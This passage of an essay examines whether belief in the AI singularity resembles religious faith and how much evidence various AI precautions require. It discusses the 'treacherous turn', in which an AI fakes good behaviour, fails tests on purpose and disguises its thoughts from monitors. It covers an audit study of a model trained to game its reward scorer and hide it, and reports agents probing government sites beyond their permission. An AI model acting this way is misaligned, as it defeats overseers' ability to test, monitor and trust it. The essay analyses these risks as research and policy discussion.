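Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* argues more directly that belief in transcendent computers and uploaded minds comes from the apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. Geraci finds the belief in both *Rolling Stone* and official US government reports, but says other approaches to robots and AI are common in Japan. This contrast is better evidence that the belief has religious roots than a resemblance between books, because Japanese and American engineers can see the same trends in computing.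 If they expect different things, culture is a plausible reason. But the difference wouldn't show whose expectations are more accurate.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace a different ancestry in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The name is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, extropians are an early and optimistic branch of them, and cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space. ("Rationalism" here means the online community around Yudkowsky, not the philosophical tradition.)

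Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members and ideas, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and provide much of the motivation for building AGI. An important link to eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also argue that the promise of a future utopia helps AI developers excuse harm to people now, including exploited workers and the targets of biased systems.

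Their critics mostly object to grouping these philosophies together. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a transhumanist think tank in 2023, called the idea a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. Ozy Brennan made a similar complaint in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024. Kurzweil, for example, looks forward to superintelligence, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building it. Anyone who argues that the same ideology drives them both has to explain why they want opposite things.

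Using the link with eugenics to argue that no singularity is coming would be a genetic fallacy. Statistics also has roots in eugenics, and its methods still work. The thesis is more useful as an account of what AI developers want, because people who care mainly about trillions of future lives may accept too much harm to those alive today. Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the history of these ideas. Engineers test a product by defining its purpose and the conditions in which it must work, and nobody can do this for a machine that is supposed to do everything. This is a reason to doubt that AGI would be safe.

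### The argument that belief rests on faith

In 2012 Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, published two essays that accuse believers of relying on faith. In the first, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello examine how people can justify belief in an event that is momentous, unseen and distant in time. Their model is the Christian miracles, which philosophers have debated for centuries. They recognise three possible bases for such a belief:

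- A rationalist has a valid deductive argument whose premises are all at least probable.
- An empiricist relies on direct perception, perhaps extended by a valid argument.
- A fideist believes with little or no evidence, so that every argument she has contains at least one premise no more likely than not.

They then test Chalmers's three-premise argument, which runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. They agree that it is valid, but deny that its premises are even probable. They think nobody has ruled out beyond reasonable doubt that the human mind can compute things no ordinary computer can, in which case people may never build human-level AI. They also look for signs of progress and find none, writing that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use language and that no machine could program as well as a mediocre novice. They conclude that belief in the singularity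 is fideistic because it meets neither the rationalist nor the empiricist standard, but they don't conclude that it is false.

The evidence about language and programming was a reasonable objection to the premise in 2012, but it now favours the premise. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude now writes most of the company's code. Bringsjord and his colleagues could reasonably ask for more than coding skill before calling human-level AI probable, but anyone who accepted their examples as evidence against the premise should now consider it more likely. Minds might still exceed ordinary computers, although most cognitive scientists assume that they don't.

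The standard also works poorly for degrees of belief. Someone who gives each of the three premises a probability of 0.6, given the ones before it, passes as a rationalist even though the chance that all three are true is only 22 per cent. Someone who gives them 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95 fails, even though her combined probability is 45 per cent. She shouldn't believe in the singularity, but estimating its chance at 45 per cent doesn't require faith.

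A commenter in the online discussion *[LINK] Charlie Stross* objected that people who offer arguments for a belief aren't fideists, even if the arguments are bad. This is a fair point about the ordinary meaning of the word. Telling bad reasoning from faith requires seeing how a person responds to a good objection, because someone who has misjudged a premise can correct it, while someone who believes on faith may not care.

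Bringsjord and his colleagues also complained that no believer had explained how superhuman intelligence would differ from ours, except in speed. Vinge replied in the same volume that a machine that could pass for human in conversation would be a weak form of superhuman intelligence if it ran much faster. That seems enough to give the forecast some content, since a scientist who did a year's work every day could transform her field without any ability that other scientists lack. Vinge also accepted that some entrepreneurs may be "somewhat fideistic", and thought the world would lose many innovations without them. That may justify letting people try things, but it doesn't make their forecasts more trustworthy.

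### Proudfoot's software immortals

Eden and colleagues also published an essay in which the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares religious texts with the writings of "techno-supernaturalists" such as Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom and the physicist Frank Tipler. She likens Bostrom's promise of "surpassing bliss" beyond human imagination to that of Maimonides, a twelfth-century rabbi, who promised a bliss in the world to come that nobody on earth can comprehend. Tipler expects future machines to bring back everyone who has ever lived, out of a sense of obligation to their "ultimate parents", but Proudfoot points out that they might feel no more obliged to us than we do to millipedes.

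Her more serious objection is that Kurzweil's account of survival leads to a contradiction. He thinks a person is a pattern of information, so copying the pattern into a computer preserves the person. But suppose that after Anna's death engineers make two copies of her pattern, Beth and Cara. On this theory Anna is Beth and Anna is also Cara, so Beth is Cara, even if Beth lives on the internet and Cara in a robot near a distant star. Moravec says that the copies gradually become different people as their experiences diverge, but if both began as Anna, the contradiction remains. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, replying to Proudfoot, suggests gradually replacing parts of a person's body with electronics so that the same person continues. This avoids copying, though it wouldn't help people who are already dead.

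Proudfoot has one example that comes close to shielding. Kurzweil concedes that a copy of him made during his lifetime would not be him, which contradicts the theory that he is a pattern. Yet he writes that his "personal philosophy remains based on patternism". Scientists also keep theories that have unsolved problems, and Kurzweil states the difficulty openly. But a contradiction is more serious than a gap, and he gives no hint of how to resolve this one. This is a good reason to doubt his promise of immortality, but not his forecast of superintelligence, because a machine could far surpass us even if no one could ever be uploaded to it.

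### Danaher and the machine that hides its aims

*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* makes a narrower comparison, which Danaher says he doesn't intend as ridicule. The comparison begins with an old argument against the existence of God. A deer burns to death in a forest fire that nobody sees. Its suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. Sceptical theists reply that God may have a reason humans know too little to see, so the fact that suffering seems pointless doesn't justify concluding that it is.

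Danaher finds the same reply in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Critics suggest testing a machine in a closed environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times. Bostrom answers that a clever enough machine with dangerous aims would behave well until people could no longer stop it, which he calls the "treacherous turn". It might fail tests on purpose to seem harmless, or even let its programmers destroy it because it predicts they will build a successor with similar aims. In both debates, a critic argues from how things seem to how they are, and a believer replies that a far greater intelligence may have purposes we can't detect.

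The reply has unwelcome consequences. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If every evil may serve some hidden good, she can't be sure that she ought to rescue the child. Danaher thinks a similar paralysis threatens anyone who takes the treacherous turn seriously, because if machines can hide their intelligence, one may already be doing so. His examples are Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson. He draws two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. One is that the idea is absurd and we should go back to trusting careful tests. The other is that Bostrom is right and should be far more worried than he is, in which case people should shut down AI research at once. Which conclusion is better depends on whether a scenario must be probable, or merely possible, before we should take it seriously.

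Good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence that a machine is safe if a dangerous machine could recognise the tests and hide its aims. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a machine has dangerous aims, and that a dangerous machine would slip up in one test out of ten, independently each time. After 50 good results in a row, the chance that it is dangerous falls below 0.1 per cent. Now suppose instead that a dangerous machine has an 80 per cent chance of recognising every test and behaving perfectly in all of them. The chance that the machine is dangerous then never falls below about 8 per cent, however many tests it passes, because the tests can only expose a machine that slips up.

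To get below 8 per cent she needs evidence other than behaviour, which researchers can gather about a machine but not about God. They can look inside the machine, examine the data that shaped it, and build deceptive models to test whether anyone can catch them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model at Anthropic to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included searching the training data and analysing the model's internal workings. The fourth, which had no access to either, failed.

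If such audits caught three in four dangerous machines and never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would lower the 8 per cent to about 2. Four teams are far too few to establish that rate, however, and the model was much less capable than the machines Bostrom worries about. He had also anticipated the method, warning that a clever enough machine might realise that people were monitoring its thoughts and disguise them. The experiment doesn't refute him, but researchers can repeat it with each new generation of models. It will count against perfect concealment if auditors go on finding planted aims as models become more capable, and in favour if they start to fail. Someone who agrees in advance to let either result change her confidence isn't shielding her belief from evidence, even though she still refuses to trust a machine's good behaviour.

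### What happens when a prophecy fails

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, led many people to expect believers to cling to a prophecy after it fails. The book describes a small group near Chicago led by Dorothy Martin, who said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. Observers secretly joined the group. When neither the flood nor the saucers came, Martin announced that the group's faith had saved the world. According to the book, members who had waited together then became keener to win converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. People who had given up jobs and possessions could reduce that discomfort by persuading others to agree with them.

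The story now looks doubtful. Using newly unsealed files from Festinger's archive, Thomas Kelly reports in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and that most members gave up their beliefs soon afterwards. The observers had also interfered by sending false psychic messages, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. Kelly argues that the psychologists knew their main claims were untrue. Martin herself continued to report messages from space for decades, but the case can no longer serve as proof that failed predictions strengthen belief.

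Other groups have reacted in both ways. Tens of thousands of Americans expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, many left the movement. Others decided that something had happened in heaven that day, and some of them founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Their revised belief is a clear case of shielding, because nobody can check what happened in heaven.

Kurzweil's and Vinge's dates for the singularity have not yet passed, and the behaviour of one flying-saucer group is not enough to predict what people who trust those dates will do if nothing happens. But we can look at how they handle evidence now.

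### Signs of drift

One sign that a forecast is becoming a matter of faith is that its date moves without explanation. Cole-Turner's article discusses Kurzweil alongside Hal Lindsey, an evangelical author who suggested in 1970 that Christ might return within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. Lindsey was still publishing prophecies long after 1988. Kurzweil has predicted the singularity for 2045 since 2005, so he doesn't show this sign, although he marks his own predictions generously, which is a related fault. *AI 2027* did lower its estimate of the pace of progress, but it published the comparison that led to the change, as a forecaster should when the evidence changes.

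Opponents can move their tests in the same way, by deciding after each new achievement that it never required intelligence, and Yudkowsky expects them to. Sometimes this is a real discovery, as when chess turned out to need less general intelligence than many people had supposed. But a critic who learns that a test was too easy should say so and name a harder one before a machine passes it.

Another sign is that people answer critics by attacking their motives. Singularity Weblog's *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* attributes the religious comparison to "intellectual poverty" and calls the singularity an ideology based wholly on logic. Kurzweil calls the view that death gives life meaning the "deathist meme", which makes it sound like an infection. On the other side, Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) says that belief in even mildly human-like AI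 "requires considerable delusion". Proudfoot uses psychological research on the fear of death to explain why people might want to believe in uploading. Such explanations are fair if somebody tests them. Researchers have tested, for example, whether forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, and found little sign of it. But these explanations don't replace an answer to the argument, because someone who believes in uploading out of fear may still be right.

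The most serious sign that a view of the singularity works like a religion is that the person holding it can't name any evidence that would change her mind. The executives who announced the singularity without defining it show this sign. Jack Clark doesn't, because his forecast comes due at the end of 2028, and neither does Rodney Brooks, an opponent who dates his predictions. Raw Story declares that there is no evidence for the singularity but doesn't say what would count as evidence, so its confidence is as hard to correct as the executives'.

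Good forecasters can occasionally show one of these signs, and a person who shows all of them may still be right by luck. Someone who notices the signs should therefore stop counting the forecaster's confidence as evidence and judge the forecast on whatever other evidence there is.

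## How much evidence each kind of action needs

Evidence that is too weak to justify believing in a singularity may still justify studying one, and evidence that justifies a study may be far too weak to justify a ban. Because a measure is worth taking only when the probability of disaster exceeds its cost divided by the loss it would prevent, a more expensive measure usually needs better evidence. So does one that is hard to undo. If a research grant turns out to be pointless, the money is gone but little else changes. The effects of a halt to AI development could outlast its reasons, because the research teams would have broken up. A graded standard for the singularity might look like this:

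| Response | Harm done if the danger is unreal | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Public discussion | Some wasted attention | A coherent argument without an obvious flaw |
| Research | Wasted money and researchers' time | The same, plus a question that research could answer |
| Monitoring and disclosure duties | Paperwork and some lost commercial secrets | Signs that the danger could grow before outsiders noticed |
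| Limits on particular systems | Late or weaker products | Tests that find a dangerous ability, or that cannot rule one out |
| A general halt | Years of lost benefits | Several independent reasons to think disaster fairly likely, and to think a halt would prevent it |

How much evidence an action needs depends on both its cost and how much of the risk it would remove. A cheap measure that removes almost none of the risk can need stronger evidence than an expensive one that removes most of it.

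The economist Alan Randall proposed a similar scheme for environmental dangers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he ties the strength of the remedy to the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the threat. He adds that a remedy likely to produce new evidence should need less of it beforehand. This is a good reason to place monitoring near the top of the table even when it costs as much as some restrictions.

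The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that people who expect to learn more should give extra value to options they can reverse. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Delaying the release by six months keeps the choice open. But waiting would also be irreversible if a machine escaped human control while a government was gathering evidence.

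### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protection against a harm before anyone has scientifically established it. A weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, covers any activity that threatens human health or the environment. It says that people should take precautions even if they haven't fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

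The weak version can seem empty. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a person can comply with it while taking no precautions, as long as she doesn't give scientific uncertainty as her excuse. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that ruling out this excuse still matters, because it rules out decision methods that require reliable probabilities before any action. Regulators have often used such methods, and people who waited for proof that asbestos was harmful acted too late.

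Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A ban on advanced AI might delay a cancer treatment or give a less careful country the lead, so a principle that forbids risky activities would forbid both the AI and the ban.

Defenders of the precautionary principle answer that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This is a good answer for asbestos, since builders could use other materials. It works less well for superintelligence, because people who expect it to cure most diseases think the stakes are enormous on both sides. Defenders can still compare the two risks, but the decision then depends on that comparison and the principle adds little.

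Reversing the burden of proof could mean requiring developers to show safety only to an agreed level, which would address critics' complaint that nobody can prove a new technology safe. That level can depend on what happens if developers can't show it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody had shown that such help was likely. In effect, the companies accepted the burden of proof, and when they couldn't meet it, they added safeguards that they could later remove instead of abandoning the product.

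### Manson's comparison with Pascal

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle: a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about what causes it, and a remedy. Turner and Hartzell explain what happens when the damage is a catastrophe and the required level of knowledge is mere possibility. The resulting "catastrophe principle" runs as follows:

1. An activity might, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe.
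2. A certain precaution would prevent that catastrophe.
3. So people should take the precaution, however improbable the catastrophe is.

Manson objects that this repeats Pascal's wager and fails in the same way. Just as there might be a god who punishes people for believing out of caution, the precaution might cause a catastrophe. For example, halting AI might leave humanity without the only machine that could have stopped a plague. If mere possibility is enough to justify a precaution, this possibility counts as much as the possibility that the machine kills everyone.

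Some models of global systems predict catastrophe if people carry on as they are. Haller, in *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, instead uses arguments parallel to those of Pascal and William James to show that self-interest favours precaution even for people who doubt these models. The models are a kind of evidence that no one has for one god over another. Manson's objection defeats arguments that rest only on a catastrophe being possible, but once there is evidence for one catastrophe, a critic has to show comparable evidence for a rival one. A critic who fears a halt because of plagues can try to do this, since engineered diseases are a real danger, but merely saying that a halt might have terrible effects is not enough.

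### Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is far too cautious as a general rule. It favors an option that yields 7 or 6 over one that yields 15 or 5, even if the 15 is almost certain.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, defended maximin as a precautionary principle under four conditions:

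- People can't know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have only very insecure estimates.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

A disastrous singularity seems to meet the first condition, and human extinction is presumably unacceptable. The second condition is much harder to satisfy. A healthy person in a rich country might accept a world without superintelligence, but someone dying of a disease that superintelligence could cure would lose a good deal by forgoing it.

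If one country halts its AI research while others continue, the halt also doesn't raise the guaranteed minimum. Extinction is still the worst outcome whether that country halts or goes ahead, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Gardiner's rule could favour a halt only if nearly everyone able to build the machine took part, or if the halt allowed time to develop a defence that worked against everyone else's machines.

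The fourth condition excludes Pascal's mugger, but it reintroduces something very like a probability. Turner and Hartzell point out that if a threat needs hardly any evidence to count, every activity is a threat, and if it needs a lot, the principle no longer applies in the uncertain cases it was meant for. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility by criteria such as precedent, analogy, coherence and explanatory power. On those criteria, a machine that speeds up AI research is a realistic possibility, since AI already speeds up some of the work. There is much less support for a machine that turns the planet into a computer overnight. A forecast of disaster can therefore be realistic in its early steps and fanciful in its last one, so Gardiner's condition has to apply to the whole chain.

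*There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule matches our intuitions about the central cases. It argues that no single rule can capture precaution, and that a collection of practices from navigation does better. Sailors slow down in fog, post lookouts and carry lifeboats, and none of these choices requires them to identify the worst possible outcome and avoid it no matter what they must give up.

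### What a warning is worth

Posting a lookout is often better than either ignoring a danger or protecting against it at once. Suppose a danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real and would then cause a loss of 300, in any unit. Protection costs 10 and works completely. Ignoring the danger costs 15 on average, and protecting now costs 10. Alternatively, people could pay 1 for monitoring and buy protection only if a warning comes. If the danger is real and the warning comes in time in 80 per cent of cases, the expected cost is

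1 + 0.05 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 300) = 4.4

If the warning comes in time in only 20 per cent of cases, the expected cost of waiting rises to 13.1, and protecting now is better. Waiting and protecting now break even when the chance of a timely warning is about 41 per cent. Two people who agree about the danger, the loss and the cost of protection can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to wait, because they may differ on how likely a timely warning is.

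The result changes if protection is expensive:

| Plan | Expected cost if protection costs 10 | Expected cost if protection costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the danger | 15 | 15 |
| Protect now | 10 | 100 |
| Monitor, with an 80% chance of a timely warning | 4.4 | 8 |
| Monitor, with a 20% chance of a timely warning | 13.1 | 14 |

When protection costs 100, monitoring is the best plan in either case, but only by a small margin when warnings usually come too late. Under maximin, protecting now is still the best choice because it limits the largest possible loss to 100. That rule leaves out the 95 per cent chance that the danger is unreal.

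These figures assume that the monitor never raises a false alarm. Suppose instead that it raises one in 10 per cent of the cases without danger, and gives a timely warning in 80 per cent of the cases with danger. An alarm then multiplies the odds of danger by eight, raising the probability from 5 to about 30 per cent. Protection that costs 10 is worthwhile above 3.3 per cent, but protection that costs 100 is worthwhile only above 33 per cent, so the alarm justifies the first but not the second. An alarm may therefore be strong enough evidence for extra safety tests but not for a halt.

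People disagree about how likely a timely warning is for AI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind defers some risks that don't seem plausible given foreseeable improvements. It expects to notice those risks before they arise, as long as safety research speeds up alongside AI, which puts it near the 80 per cent case. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument that an agreed sign may never come will be nearer the 20 per cent case. Bengio and colleagues give that view some support, reporting that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

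A warning is timely only if people can act on it before the harm occurs. If a sign appears two years before a disaster and a government needs three years to pass a law and hire inspectors, the warning comes too late, however clear it is. Drafting the law beforehand and rehearsing a shutdown could cut the delay to a few months. These preparations cost little compared with a halt. They strengthen the case for waiting for a warning before halting, and they improve the chance of surviving if one comes.

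### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to arrive and hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had described the same choice and two ways of easing it. Some risk frameworks require specific protective measures when new evidence of danger appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

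The dilemma is hardest when the only options are strict limits now or nothing until later. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that debates about AI regulation often overlook the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that poor understanding of a risk can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules straight away, because those help people understand the risk.

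They propose fifteen such goals, including registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess them, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine and the United States met one.

The main reason Casper and colleagues give is that the existing evidence is skewed. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. They also quote legal guidance warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help an opposing lawyer. Where a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, a developer that investigates a danger may create evidence against itself. Requiring developers to investigate and report dangers removes some of the incentive not to look for them.

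Supporters of precaution also worry that demands for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, as when tobacco companies made them in the 1960s. The tobacco example is subject to selection bias, because people remember the warnings that turned out to be right. But Steel also examined supposed cases of excessive precaution, and found that regulators had often done nothing or taken mild, easily reversed steps, such as putting a warning label on products that contained saccharin.

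Not everyone Casper and colleagues criticise opposes disclosure. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers say that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before they pursue "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues complain that the paper's proposals are vague and that five of its authors left out their ties to industry. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but the principle is sound, and most of Casper and colleagues' fifteen goals are not highly committal. The arguments in both papers are compatible with supporting an incident register and opposing a ban.

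In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He called for an approach based on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He seems to have applied roughly the graded standard, requiring more evidence for restricting releases than for requiring disclosure.

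Casper and colleagues say that the risk of making a few companies register unnecessarily is practically negligible. This is plausible for a single form, but fifteen duties together could be a burden, particularly for a small developer. Disclosure can also be uninformative, if a dangerous model and a safe one would come with the same reassuring report. A disclosure law should therefore require results that would differ between the two, such as those from tests that an outsider chose.

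### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that estimates of extinction risk are reliable enough to guide governments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They prefer this to restricting who may have powerful models, because they think restriction is hard to enforce and concentrates power in a few companies whose failure would then affect everybody. They would put many defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters, which can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

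Bengio and colleagues expect that safeguards will fail to prevent some incidents, and give similar examples: stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new kinds of threat. Such measures also have other benefits that offset part of their cost. Suppose that hardening a power grid costs 10 and removes a tenth of the risk of an AI disaster that would cause a loss of 300. On that basis alone, it is worth doing only if the risk is above 33 per cent. But if it also prevents ordinary damage worth 9, from storms and human hackers, the remaining cost is 1 and the threshold falls to 3.3 per cent, so people who think the disaster unlikely can also support the work.

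Resilience cannot help anyone recover from extinction, but it can make extinction less likely if a disaster would have to pass through stages at which people could stop it, such as a failed power grid or an engineered disease that hospitals notice early. The case for relying on resilience is therefore strongest against slow or partial failures. Someone who expects a machine to overcome every defence within days should think resilience removes very little of the risk, and will want restrictions instead.

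### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

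Outside evaluators cost little and produce information, so a modest chance of danger is enough to justify using them. A coordinated slowdown in AI development could delay benefits for everyone, so justifying it requires a higher probability of disaster or good reason to think the extra time would prevent one.

A company can also want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone. Suppose slowing down costs a company 2, and the company faces a 5 per cent risk of losing 300. If its rivals slow down too, slowing down removes a fifth of that risk, which saves 3 on average, more than the cost. If they carry on, it removes only a fiftieth, which saves 0.3. Anthropic took a position of this kind in February, when it dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would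 no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is consistent but convenient, because each company can use it to wait indefinitely for the others.

OpenAI went further with its own models by pausing training. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This reverses the burden of proof, because the company now needs evidence of safety to continue training. The evidence behind the pause was more ordinary than a forecast of superintelligence, since agents had already probed sites they were not supposed to.

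Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His standard for a delay is evidence of a problem with a particular product. That suits dangers that tests can find in a single model, but not a danger that comes from competition, in which every company has less time to test because its rivals are hurrying.

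Donald Trump, the American president, vowed never to "stifle" AI, yet on the same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A graded standard allows someone to support audits while opposing a slowdown, but not to rule out a slowdown forever, however strong the evidence. Those who want a slowdown likewise need to say what evidence would end it. OpenAI's condition is confidence in its safeguards, which outsiders can't check until the company names the tests those safeguards have to pass.
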